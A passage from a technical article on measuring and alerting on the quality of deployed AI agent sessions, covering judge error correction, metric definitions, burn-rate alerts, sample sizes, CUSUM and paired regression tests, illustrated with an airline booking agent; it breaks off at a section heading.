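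The judge that read only the request and the reply had no way to detect four of the six kinds of fault, because they left the reply exactly as it was in the clean session. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the sessions with these faults, depending on the kind. Mohammadi compared each faulty session with the clean one it came from and found that the judge flagged both equally often, so its flags on these faults were all false alarms.

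The same model flagged all 200 of these faults when it received every step and instructions to check them. It caught only 18% of another kind of fault, a false promise added to the end of the reply. A majority vote of three runs brought no measurable improvement. With just 100 clean sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would matter a lot if bad sessions were rare.

The percentages won't carry over to a live service, because these were small models and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. But an airline could use the same method by taking a correct booking session, removing the step where the customer agrees to the fee, and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

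### Recording facts before scoring them

A single verdict doesn't show which part of the session it depends on. In November 2026, Ren and Ahn proposed having a model, or a program where possible, record small facts without scoring them, then using fixed rules to turn those facts into a label. For a flight change, the facts might include the date the customer asked for, the date in the booking, whether the customer accepted the fee beforehand and how many times they had to correct the agent. If two judges disagree, the airline can see which fact they disagree about.

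Ren and Ahn had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately record facts about 107 sessions of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team runs, then used rules to turn each model's facts into outcomes. A session was "blocked" if the user gave up or became frustrated, and "struggled" if the user had to repeat a request or repair the context at least once. The rest were "smooth", except for single-turn sessions, which had too little evidence for an outcome. The outcomes based on the two models' facts agreed with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.63 when each model chose the outcome directly.

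Part of that improvement may come from the 46 of 107 sessions that ended up in the single-turn group, because a program can count turns without judgement. The gain was smaller for scores of answer quality, from 0.81 to 0.86 on a measure of agreement between numerical ratings.

Ren and Ahn also had no human labels to compare with, and they acknowledge that two models can agree and both be wrong. This happened in their own audit. To save money, they first gave the models only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text. Based on these extracts, 18 of 20 reports appeared free of contradictions. When the models got the full text, only one of the 20 did.

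Even if fixed rules don't improve agreement, they make it possible to update old labels without rereading the sessions. If the airline raises its waiting limit from 10 to 15 minutes, it can recompute the labels from the recorded waiting times. It should then track which version of the rules produced each label.

### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The reported rate of bad sessions is then 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%.

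Now suppose an update to the judge lowers its specificity to 90%. It still flags 80 bad sessions, but false alarms rise to 90, so the reported rate of bad sessions rises to 17%. That is more than a third higher than before, even though the agent hasn't changed.

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Let r be the true share of bad sessions, f the share that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged sessions are the bad ones that the judge catches plus the others that it flags by mistake:

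f = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with r gives f = r × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore:

**r = (f + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)**

Before the update, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 10%. After it, the new specificity gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 10% again. If the airline kept using the old specificity, it would get 16%. It should therefore keep a set of human-labeled sessions and rerun the judge on them after every update.

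This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to the share of correct answers, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has the equivalent formula for failure rates. It depends on several assumptions:

- The judge does better than chance, so Se + Sp is greater than 1.
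- The human labels used to measure its errors are correct.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on those sessions as on live ones. The share of bad sessions can differ.
- Every session is either bad or not bad. Unknown sessions need separate treatment.

The assumption about equal error rates is the hardest to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. A model had classified 65,704 pairs, and its sensitivity and specificity were estimated from 164 pairs with known answers. None of the 164 compared one human reviewer with another, so the study had to assume that the error rates also held for such pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

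The formula corrects the overall rate and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

#### How precise the corrected rate is

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance:

Var(r) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of sessions the judge labelled, m₁ the number of bad sessions with human labels, and m₀ the number of other sessions with human labels. If the airline measured the judge on 50 bad sessions and 100 others, the corrected rate would be 10%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. Adding 300 labelled sessions that aren't bad would narrow this margin to about 4 points, while adding 300 bad ones would hardly change it, because small errors in the specificity affect the corrected rate most when most sessions are fine.

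If the airline had instead ignored the judge and had people label 150 randomly chosen sessions, the margin would have been about 5 points. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they assessed there was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

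A judge may therefore not be worth using if the airline only needs to estimate the rate once. It is more useful when the airline wants to know which sessions are bad, or can use the same error rates for many weeks.

However, reusing the error rates is risky when the agent changes. Suppose a new version of the booking agent reduces bad sessions from 10% to 8%, but writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 90%. The judge flags 15.6% of the new version's sessions. With the old error rates, the formula estimates that 14% are bad, so the new version appears worse than the old one.

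Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, although with exam answers instead of agent sessions. On biology questions, one judge's Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Because the formula divides by this number, a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before sharing them between models, and treating every estimate with caution when Se + Sp − 1 is low.

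## How do ambiguous definitions mislead monitoring?

Two analysts can agree on the outcome of every session and still report very different rates of good ones. Suppose the airline checks a month's 1,000 eligible sessions and finds this:

| Outcome | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Verified complete, with no correction from the customer | 600 |
| Verified complete after the customer corrected the agent | 80 |
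| Verified failure, and the customer complained | 120 |
| Verified failure, with no complaint | 50 |
| Unknown, with no complaint | 150 |

The analysts could turn these counts into at least four rates:

| What counts as "good" | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed without a correction | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Completed, among sessions with a known outcome | 680 ÷ 850 | 80% |
| Not known to be bad | 830 ÷ 1,000 | 83% |
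| No complaint | 880 ÷ 1,000 | 88% |

Each of the four rates has a use. The 60% rate measures how often the agent gets a booking right without help, and the 88% rate helps the airline decide how many people it needs to answer complaints. But a dashboard that labels any of them "good sessions" misleads readers who take it for the completion rate.

The agent completed at least 680 sessions and failed in at least 170, so the true completion rate is between 68% and 83% and cannot be 88%. The 80% figure is right only if the agent completed 120 of the 150 unknown sessions. If customers are more likely to disappear when something goes wrong, 80% is too high.

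### A trend created by a new definition

If the airline reports that 60% of sessions were good in May and then starts counting corrected sessions as good too, the same performance in June gives 68%. On a chart, the agent seems to have improved by eight percentage points.

Two suppliers of customer-service agents made changes like this in 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that its automated resolution rate used to count only "verified" resolutions, where extra signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Since 18 May, the rate has also included "contained" resolutions, where the agent handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up but no such signals confirm the outcome. The denominator stayed the same, so the change can only raise the rate. For a company with 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000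 conversations, the rate would rise from 50% to 65%. Zendesk told customers to expect an increase, and it still charges only for verified resolutions.

Intercom changed the denominator of the resolution rate for its agent, Fin. The rate used to include every conversation in which Fin was active, but since July it has excluded those in which Fin had no opportunity to answer. In Intercom's worked example, Fin was active in 750 of 1,000 conversations, had the opportunity to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the resolution rate from 33% to 50%, although Fin resolved no more conversations. A separate automation rate, which divides resolved conversations by all 1,000, stays at 25%.

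The new rate reasonably leaves out customers who type "Hi" and never ask anything, but it also leaves out customers whom Fin passed to staff because it had reached a usage limit. Those customers may well have had a request the agent was meant to handle, so they should stay in the denominator of a session success rate.

### Teams that count differently

Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket allows free changes, gets an answer and leaves. Two days later, the customer returns to the same chat because the answer was wrong. How three products would have treated the original conversation depends on how long each one waits:

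- In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, it can count as resolved as soon as the session times out.
- Fin counts an "assumed resolution" after 24 hours of silence, then deducts it when the customer comes back.
- Zendesk waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires an AI evaluation of the answer, so it has not counted a resolution yet.

An airline comparing two agents on different products would partly be comparing these rules. Under Fin's rule, if a frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help, and Fin doesn't detect the frustration and hand the conversation over, Intercom counts a resolution and charges $0.99.

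Teams in the same company can have this problem too. Here are the flight-change sessions from above next to 1,000 sessions from a baggage team:

| Team | Complete | Failed | Unknown | Complete, out of all | Complete, out of known outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight changes | 680 | 170 | 150 | 68% | 80% |
| Baggage | 720 | 230 | 50 | 72% | 76% |

The baggage team is ahead if unknown sessions are included in the denominator and behind if they are excluded. If each team chose the formula that favored it, the flight-change team would report 80% and the baggage team 76%, both calculated correctly.

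A stricter definition of success lowers some agents' success rates more than others', so a fixed adjustment can't convert one rate into the other. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluated business agents that handle some cases alone and send the rest to people for review. Its main analysis counted a case as a success if the agent reached the right verdict. When the agent also had to avoid disqualifying process faults, success rates on the same runs fell by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the system. At one setting, the stricter definition raised the share of cases sent to review from about 38% to 100% for two systems that used Gemini Flash models. The choice of definition could therefore determine whether a company deploys these agents.

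### Failures that turn into unknowns

Now suppose the airline requires a second reviewer to confirm every failure. The reviewer has no time for 70 of the 170 failed sessions, so those become unknown. Nothing has changed for customers, but several rates improve:

| Rate | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad sessions | 17% | 10% |
| Completed, among known outcomes | 80% | 87% |
| Not known to be bad | 83% | 90% |
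| Completed, out of all sessions | 68% | 68% |

Only the completion rate out of all sessions stays the same, but it also changes when the airline investigates more of its unknown sessions. If staff investigate 100 of the original 150 and find that the agent completed 60 of them, the rate rises from 68% to 74%, again with no change in the agent.

Reporting the range for the true completion rate shows that the airline lost information after the new review rule, because the range widens from 68–83% to 68–90%.

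Similarly, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) marks a run as inconclusive if its checks can't run or the simulated world fails for reasons outside the agent. It never counts these runs as passes, and it reports them separately for each configuration. If an agent stops to ask a question that the simulated user's instructions don't answer, the run still passes or fails based on whether the agent met the goal. Otherwise, an agent could avoid failures by asking unanswerable questions.

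### One rubric for two different groups

A shared definition makes labels consistent, but the sessions being compared may still differ. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new customer-service agent at a financial platform. After its launch, reviewers used the same rubric to assess 1,508 of its sessions and 1,508 from the older system, which only retrieved help articles and answered from them. The new agent's sessions were 89.52% accurate, compared with 79.00% for the older system.

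This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. But the two samples came from separate entry points to the service. Nobody assigned customers at random or matched the sessions, so one entry point may have received easier questions.

Suppose both systems answered 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly. If 78% of the new agent's questions were easy and only 36% of the older system's were, the two would score 89.5% and 79.0%, almost exactly the reported figures. A difference in difficulty that large seems unlikely, and the new agent may well be better. But the comparison can't show how much better, and Wu and colleagues call it descriptive rather than causal.

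Their other tests avoid this problem by running the same 200 sessions through four versions of the new agent. Accuracy ranged from 86.5% to 92.5%. The mix of questions can't explain this difference because it was the same for every version, but with only 200 sessions, they don't claim that the difference is statistically significant. On live traffic, an operator could send customers to the two systems at random, or at least compare sessions with the same type of request.

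### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The report draws on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Its stated total is over 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

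They sorted what people monitor into six categories. The questions here apply them to the booking agent:

| Category | Example for the booking agent |
| --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the agent still book the right flight? |
| Operational | Is the service consistently available and fast? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand what the agent did? |
| Security | Can someone trick it into changing a stranger's booking? |
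| Compliance | Does it follow the rules on personal data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of passengers get worse service? |

"Monitoring quality" could mean any of these. A session label mostly covers functionality, plus waiting times, customer effort and any rules the operator has made hard constraints. It can't reveal large-scale impacts, which appear only across many sessions. A high share of good sessions is weak evidence of security if nobody has tried to attack the agent.

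Workshop participants complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". One blamed "non-standardized logic for generating metrics across use cases" for making it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could depart from it before someone had to act. According to one paper in the review, the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance.

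Rao and colleagues collected these views without measuring how common they are, and the literature review covers only papers released by June 2025. They document the lack of standard definitions but don't supply any, so operators still have to write their own.

### A specification for a session metric

Most of the errors above come from decisions that nobody wrote down. One page is enough to record them. This version for the booking agent is a proposal, and another operator could reasonably fill in every row differently:

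| Field | Booking agent |
| --- | --- |
| **Unit** | One customer request. The session starts with the first message about it and ends when the customer closes the chat, the agent hands over to a person, or 30 minutes pass without a message. A return within 24 hours about the same request continues the session. |
| **Eligibility** | Every session with a customer request, including those in which the agent crashed. Tests and chats without a request don't count. If a request is outside the agent's job, the goal is a proper hand-over. |
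| **Evidence** | Booking and payment records come first, then a reading of the full trace. Complaints and ratings can prompt a check but don't decide the label. The agent's own report of success counts for nothing. |
| **Rule** | Bad if the agent broke a hard constraint or missed the goal. Degraded if the session missed a written limit, such as ten minutes of waiting or one correction. Otherwise good. The success rate is good sessions divided by eligible sessions. |
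| **Unknowns** | They stay in the denominator. Every report gives their share and the resulting range for the success rate. |
| **Waiting period** | The official label is the one that applies 14 days after the session. Later evidence goes into a separate revision. |
| **Judge version** | The exact model, the version of its prompt, and the date and results of its last test against human labels. |
| **Owner** | The head of service quality, who settles disputed cases and approves changes. |
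| **Change procedure** | Each change gets a version number and a start date. The team applies the old and new rules to the same four weeks of sessions and publishes both results. |

Suppose 60 of the 80 corrected sessions in the opening example had one correction and the other 20 had more. If the completed sessions broke no hard constraints and missed no other limits, the specification gives 660 good sessions, 20 degraded, 170 bad and 150 unknown. The success rate is 66%, or 81% if every unknown session turned out to be good.

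The owner decides whether a disputed session is bad or unknown, so the owner should not be someone whose bonus depends on the rate. The agent's builders have a reason to prefer unknown.

#### When the judge changes

The judge needs its own field because replacing it can change the results in ways that a simple correction can't repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three model families score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

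- If the new judge scores everything higher or lower but keeps the order, the operator can recalibrate the scores. The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly like this, with slightly more lenient scores.
- If the order changes, no conversion of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the operator has to score the old items again.
- If the judge stops telling items apart, the operator shouldn't use it. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each.

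Zhang and Yang suggest detecting these changes with about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of items before the new judge scores anything important. The items should come from the operator's own work, because an update can affect scoring on some tasks but not others. After the Mistral update that flattened the scores for research proposals, the judge could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

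A supplier can also change a judge without announcing it, so retesting the judge only after known updates isn't enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) instead has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. A decline in the booking agent can't alter these items, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another as the judge, this method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The items were written answers and summaries, so the method still needs testing on whole agent sessions.

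#### Versions and backfilling

Scoring the same sessions under both versions of a rule separates a change in the sessions from a change in the definition. Suppose the booking agent scores 60% in May under version 1, which rejects corrected sessions, and 70% in June under version 2, which accepts them. If version 1 gives 62% for June, eight of the ten points come from the new rule. The other two may reflect a change in the sessions or chance.

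Backfilling means applying a new definition to old sessions so that the whole chart uses one rule. Zendesk is doing this for conversations up to two years back. This will make the trend on its dashboard consistent, but the trend will no longer match figures that customers copied into earlier reports. Customers should therefore note the version of the definition next to any figure they copy.

Intercom's data under the new definition goes back only to October 2025, and existing custom reports keep the old definition. Users could switch standard dashboards between the two during a transition that ended on 3 August 2026. After that, a manager could see 33% in an old custom report while a colleague saw 50% on a standard dashboard for the same month. Fin labels the old metrics "legacy" when someone builds a new chart, which helps only if people keep the label when they put the chart in slides.

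Backfilling is quick only if the operator recorded the underlying facts, such as the number of corrections, as well as the labels. Otherwise, someone has to reread the traces, or at least a random sample from each month. Copilot Studio displays analytics for only the last 360 days, so the airline can't even compare this week with the same week last year unless it has exported its data.

The airline should relabel each past session using only the evidence that was available 14 days after it ended. Otherwise, January's sessions, relabelled in December, would look worse than November's just because customers had had more time to complain.

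### Do use cases differ too much for shared definitions?

Some practitioners would object that a common definition cannot work, since a good flight change has little in common with a good code review. Rao and colleagues list this dependence on the use case as a barrier to monitoring, and there is evidence that results transfer badly between deployments. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) found that one configuration change improved a system's recognition of what users wanted by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, reduced it by 3.4 points in another and had no effect in a third.

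Teams can agree on the labels, the order of the checks, the treatment of unknowns and the fields of the specification, while each team fills in its own goal, constraints and limits. Shared limits and targets are harder to justify, because ten minutes may be too long for a flight change and far too short for moving a database. Grynets and colleagues built their testing system in roughly this way. Each application supplies its own data, evaluator and metrics but connects through the same small interface, and the system blocks comparisons between values from different contexts.

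A similar approach has worked in live customer service. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes one evaluation process for five agents, in areas from logistics to debt management, with a different rubric for each. It compares each agent's tNPS, a measure of how customers perceive the service, with that of expert human staff. Four agents scored within about 1 to 10 points of the humans, while the debt agent scored 23.6 points lower. Comparing each agent with people who do the same work is fairer than ranking the five against each other, because customers with overdue loans may be less happy whoever helps them.

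A shared format lets a manager see that the password-reset and debt-advice teams both kept sessions with unknown outcomes in the denominator and waited 14 days. It doesn't make a 90% success rate for password resets better than a 70% rate for debt advice.

The objection is strongest for agents whose results nobody can check. If an agent suggests holiday destinations, its sessions leave no database entry to check, and two experts may disagree about whether the advice was good. 20% of its sessions might be rated good, 10% bad and 70% unknown, so the true success rate could be anywhere between 20% and 90%. The agent's operator would learn more from measuring customer satisfaction, as long as they label it as customer satisfaction on the dashboard.

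## When should a change in session quality raise an alert?

Once an airline has a written definition of a good session, it can decide how far the share of good sessions may fall before someone has to act. An alert can be a page, which interrupts an engineer at any hour, or a ticket, which waits for the next working day. The best-known method for choosing between them comes from web services with heavy traffic and needs changes to work for agents.

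### Google's burn-rate alerts

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from one of the company's books on running large services, judges an alert rule by four properties:

- Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a significant event, meaning one that uses up a large part of the error budget.
- Recall is the share of significant events that trigger an alert.
- Detection time is how long the alert takes to fire.
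- Reset time is how long it keeps firing after someone has fixed the problem.

Improving one property of an alert, such as detection speed or precision, often makes another worse. Suppose a service's target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days. A rule that fires whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds. But ten minutes at a 0.1% failure rate use only 0.02% of the failures allowed for the month (the error budget), so a team could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target. A 36-hour window gives better precision, but after a total outage the alert keeps firing for about 36 hours because the old failures stay in the average. If the rule instead requires the error rate to stay too high for a full hour, a total outage uses 140% of the month's error budget before the alert fires.

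Google's solution relies on the burn rate:

**burn rate = share of events that fall short ÷ share that the target allows**

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts as long as the period. Google suggests paging someone when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4.

A single threshold misses slower losses. If the alert fires at a burn rate of 36, a service with a steady rate of 35 uses its whole budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it. Google combines several thresholds, with lower ones for longer windows. It also pairs each long window with a short one, usually a twelfth as long. The alert fires only if the burn rate is too high in both. The long window shows that the loss is significant, and the short one shows that it is still happening. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the one-hour alert starts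 after about five minutes and stops about five minutes after the failures do. Without the short window, it would continue for an hour.

This table shows what share of events must fall short to trigger each of Google's suggested alerts under three different targets:

| Alert | Windows | Burn rate | 99.9% target | 95% target | 85% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page | 1 hour and 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 72% | Impossible |
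| Page | 6 hours and 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 30% | 90% |
| Ticket | 24 hours and 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 15% | 45% |
| Ticket | 3 days and 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 15% |

### Where the method breaks for agents

Few agents come close to 99.9% good sessions. If the airline's target is 85%, 15% of sessions can fall short within the budget, so the burn rate can't exceed 100 ÷ 15 = 6.7, even if every session falls short. The usual page at a burn rate of 14.4 can never fire, and the one at 6 fires only if at least 90% of sessions fall short for hours. Google gives the same warning for a 90% target. The airline can keep the method but needs its own thresholds. For example, if half of all sessions fall short for six hours, the burn rate is 3.3, which may well justify a page.

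Agents also tend to have fewer sessions than web services have requests. At 1,000 sessions a week, the booking agent averages about six an hour, so many five-minute windows will contain none. For services with little traffic, Google suggests adding artificial requests, combining related services, making single failures less harmful, or lowering the target. When services are combined, though, a small one can fail completely without much effect on the total.

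A burn rate compares quality with the target, so an alert based on it can miss a decline that stays above the target. If good sessions fall from 90% to 86%, the burn rate rises from 0.67 to 0.93 and no alert fires, even though the share of sessions that are not good has grown by 40%. An error budget also gives a slow session the same weight as an unauthorised charge. The airline therefore needs separate alerts for declines from the baseline and for severe single sessions.

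### How many sessions it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the airline compares the share of bad sessions in two periods of equal size. It has to choose two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test still reports a change 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the change is real and as large as assumed, the test detects it 80% of the time. The number of sessions needed in each period is then roughly:

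**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of bad sessions before and after the change. The 1.96 comes from the significance level of a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 sessions per period.

| Rise in bad sessions | Sessions needed per period |
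| --- | --- |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 30% | about 60 |

With 1,000 sessions a week, the airline would need almost four weeks of new sessions to detect a rise to 12%. If it already knows from many months of data that the normal rate is 10%, it needs only about 1,900 new sessions, or just under two weeks' worth.

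Measuring the affected traffic separately helps more. Suppose the rise to 12% comes from a fault in a tenth of traffic, such as bookings that involve a second airline. The bad rate there has risen from 10% to 30%, while everything else is unchanged. About 60 sessions per period from that slice are enough to detect the fault, and the airline gets that many in about four days.

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent. If a travel agency sends 30 requests about the same cancelled flight, they may all fail for the same reason, and the airline learns less from them than from 30 unrelated requests.

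### The cost of watching many slices

The airline doesn't know in advance where the next fault will be, so it might test 50 slices every week. If nothing has changed, 50 tests at the 5% level give an average of 2.5 false alerts per round, or 130 a year. If the tests are independent, each round has a 92% chance of at least one false alert. About half of the false alerts will be for apparent improvements, which nobody needs to investigate urgently, but the rest will look like real faults.

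The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each slice is then tested at 0.1%, and the chance of any false alert in a round is at most 5%. With this stricter threshold, detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes about 130 sessions per period instead of 60. Each slice the airline adds makes faults in all the others a little harder to detect, so it should choose slices where it has reason to expect separate faults. Software version, task type and partner airline are good candidates. For Claude Code's deletion bug, the right slice would have been sessions resumed after an idle hour.

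Repeating a test every week creates the same problem over time. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction across a fixed number of scheduled checks. It also tests whether a change is large enough to make the current decision a poor one, rather than whether anything has changed. Similarly, the airline could alert only when the evidence shows that the bad rate is at least two points above its baseline. With enough data, even a harmless rise of 0.1 points would be statistically significant and would otherwise trigger an alert.

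### A running sum with an alarm threshold

With sequential change detection, operators can check for a change in quality after every session instead of waiting to compare whole periods. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed models this way. They calculate a running statistic from the sessions so far and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, which they set to limit false alarms while quality is normal.

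The classic example is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Researchers later proved that it is optimal in certain settings and adapted it to yes-or-no data such as "bad" and "not bad". *Many Steps into One* (2026) reviews this work.

Suppose 10% of the booking agent's sessions are normally bad and the airline wants to know quickly if this doubles. A bad session is twice as likely under the higher rate, so it is strong evidence of a change. Any other session is slightly less likely, so it is weak evidence against one. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.69 and −0.12, which are roughly in the proportion 6 to −1. The procedure is:

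1. Start the sum at 0.
2. Add 6 for each bad session and subtract 1 for any other session.
3. If the sum falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold.

Here is a short run with a threshold of 20:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
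| Bad? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 18 | 17 | 23 |

Session 3 is bad, but the next four good sessions cancel almost all of its effect. The cluster of bad sessions that starts at session 8 triggers the alarm at session 14. Without the reset to 0, months of good sessions would build up a large negative sum, which the bad sessions from a new fault would have to cancel before they could trigger the alarm.

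A threshold of 20 is too low for real use because the sum reaches it about once every 250 sessions even if the bad rate stays at 10%. With a threshold of 60, a false alarm occurs about once every 29,000 sessions, or roughly twice a year for this airline. If the bad rate doubles, the alarm goes off after about 135 sessions on average, or about a day.

The weights are designed to detect a change of a particular size. The sum tends to rise only when more than one session in seven is bad, so if the share of bad sessions rises from 10% to 12%, the alarm takes about 3,000 sessions to trigger. An airline that cares about small declines can run another sum with different weights and accept a longer wait.

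These figures again assume independent sessions, but Xie stresses that real interactions depend on each other. The airline should therefore test the rule on several past months without known faults and raise the threshold if the rule triggers too many alarms.

The same method can work within a session. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is from step to step, and calls a model judge only when a closer look is needed.

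#### Why late labels slow the alarm

A bad session can't affect the sum until someone or something labels it. If the airline waits 14 days for the official label, an alarm that should take one day takes 15. If the bad rate doubles from 10% to 20% at 1,000 sessions a week, about 210 extra customers have a bad session before the alarm, compared with about 14 if labels are immediate.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how label delays affect alerts for a classifier whose performance declined over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. The alert was set to fire when precision fell more than 5% from its baseline. It fired soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but lagged by several steps when they were a week late. When labels were a month late, it never fired during the simulation.

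Until ground truth arrives, operators have only indirect evidence, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that the quality of this evidence is often unknown. Şenol found that an agent's answers can stay stable while becoming less accurate. Şenol also tested statistical alarms, but none could reliably detect deliberate changes in task difficulty within a set delay without also raising false alarms when the difficulty was constant.

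The airline can partly avoid the problem by running two sums. One uses a check of the booking database a minute after each session, which quickly finds seats on the wrong flight. The other uses the 14-day labels and detects faults that only customers notice. Combining the two kinds of evidence in one sum would be misleading, because successes that a program can confirm would arrive before failures that depend on complaints.

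### Rerunning a fixed test set

The nightly set of booking tasks that measures the agent's reliability can also trigger alerts. The correct answers are known in advance, so there is no wait for labels, and any change in the results must come from the agent, the grading or chance.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or underlying documents change. The tests should cover core workflows and past failures. But an operator may not know when a supplier has changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from over four months of hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details when asked. Suspected changes are a good reason to rerun the tests on a schedule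 as well, though they don't necessarily mean that quality has declined.

#### A paired test for small declines

When the same tasks are run before and after a change, comparing only the two success rates wastes information. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compare the results task by task. Their method, developed at Amazon, is a one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't help to show which version is better, so the test uses only the other two counts:

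- b is the number of tasks that the old version passed and the new one failed.
- c is the number that the old version failed and the new one passed.

The statistic is b ÷ (b + c). If the versions are equally good, each changed result is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the statistic should be close to one half. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

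Suppose the airline runs 500 booking tasks on two versions of its agent:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Old version passes** | 430 | 22 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 40 |

The success rate has fallen from 90.4% to 87.6%. Of the 30 results that changed, 22 became worse, so the statistic is 0.73. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of at least 22 becoming worse would be 0.8%, so this is good evidence of a decline. A one-sided test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 8% and probably wouldn't raise an alert.

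Kübler and colleagues tested the method on language models that engineers had compressed or otherwise changed to run more cheaply. Rerunning an unchanged model altered 1.3% of the scores, and harmless changes such as different hardware altered up to 2.8%. The method flagged none of these differences. The smallest decline it flagged was 0.3 percentage points, in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stored part of its working memory at lower precision.

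That result needed about 20,000 questions. If the airline uses 500 tasks and 10% of them change their result between runs, the smallest decline it could detect with 80% power is about 3.5 percentage points. Agents may also vary more from run to run than models answering single questions, which would make small declines harder to detect. If the airline runs each task several times, it should compare the success rates for each task. Kübler and colleagues provide a version of the test for such scores.

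They also suggest three ways to combine results from several groups of tasks. Pooling all the changed results works best when the decline affects many groups, and testing the largest standardised drop works best when the decline affects only one. Fisher's method, which combines the groups' p-values, is a compromise. The airline could use the pooled test for a new model and the largest-drop test for an update to a single tool.

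#### Shorter tests at Meta

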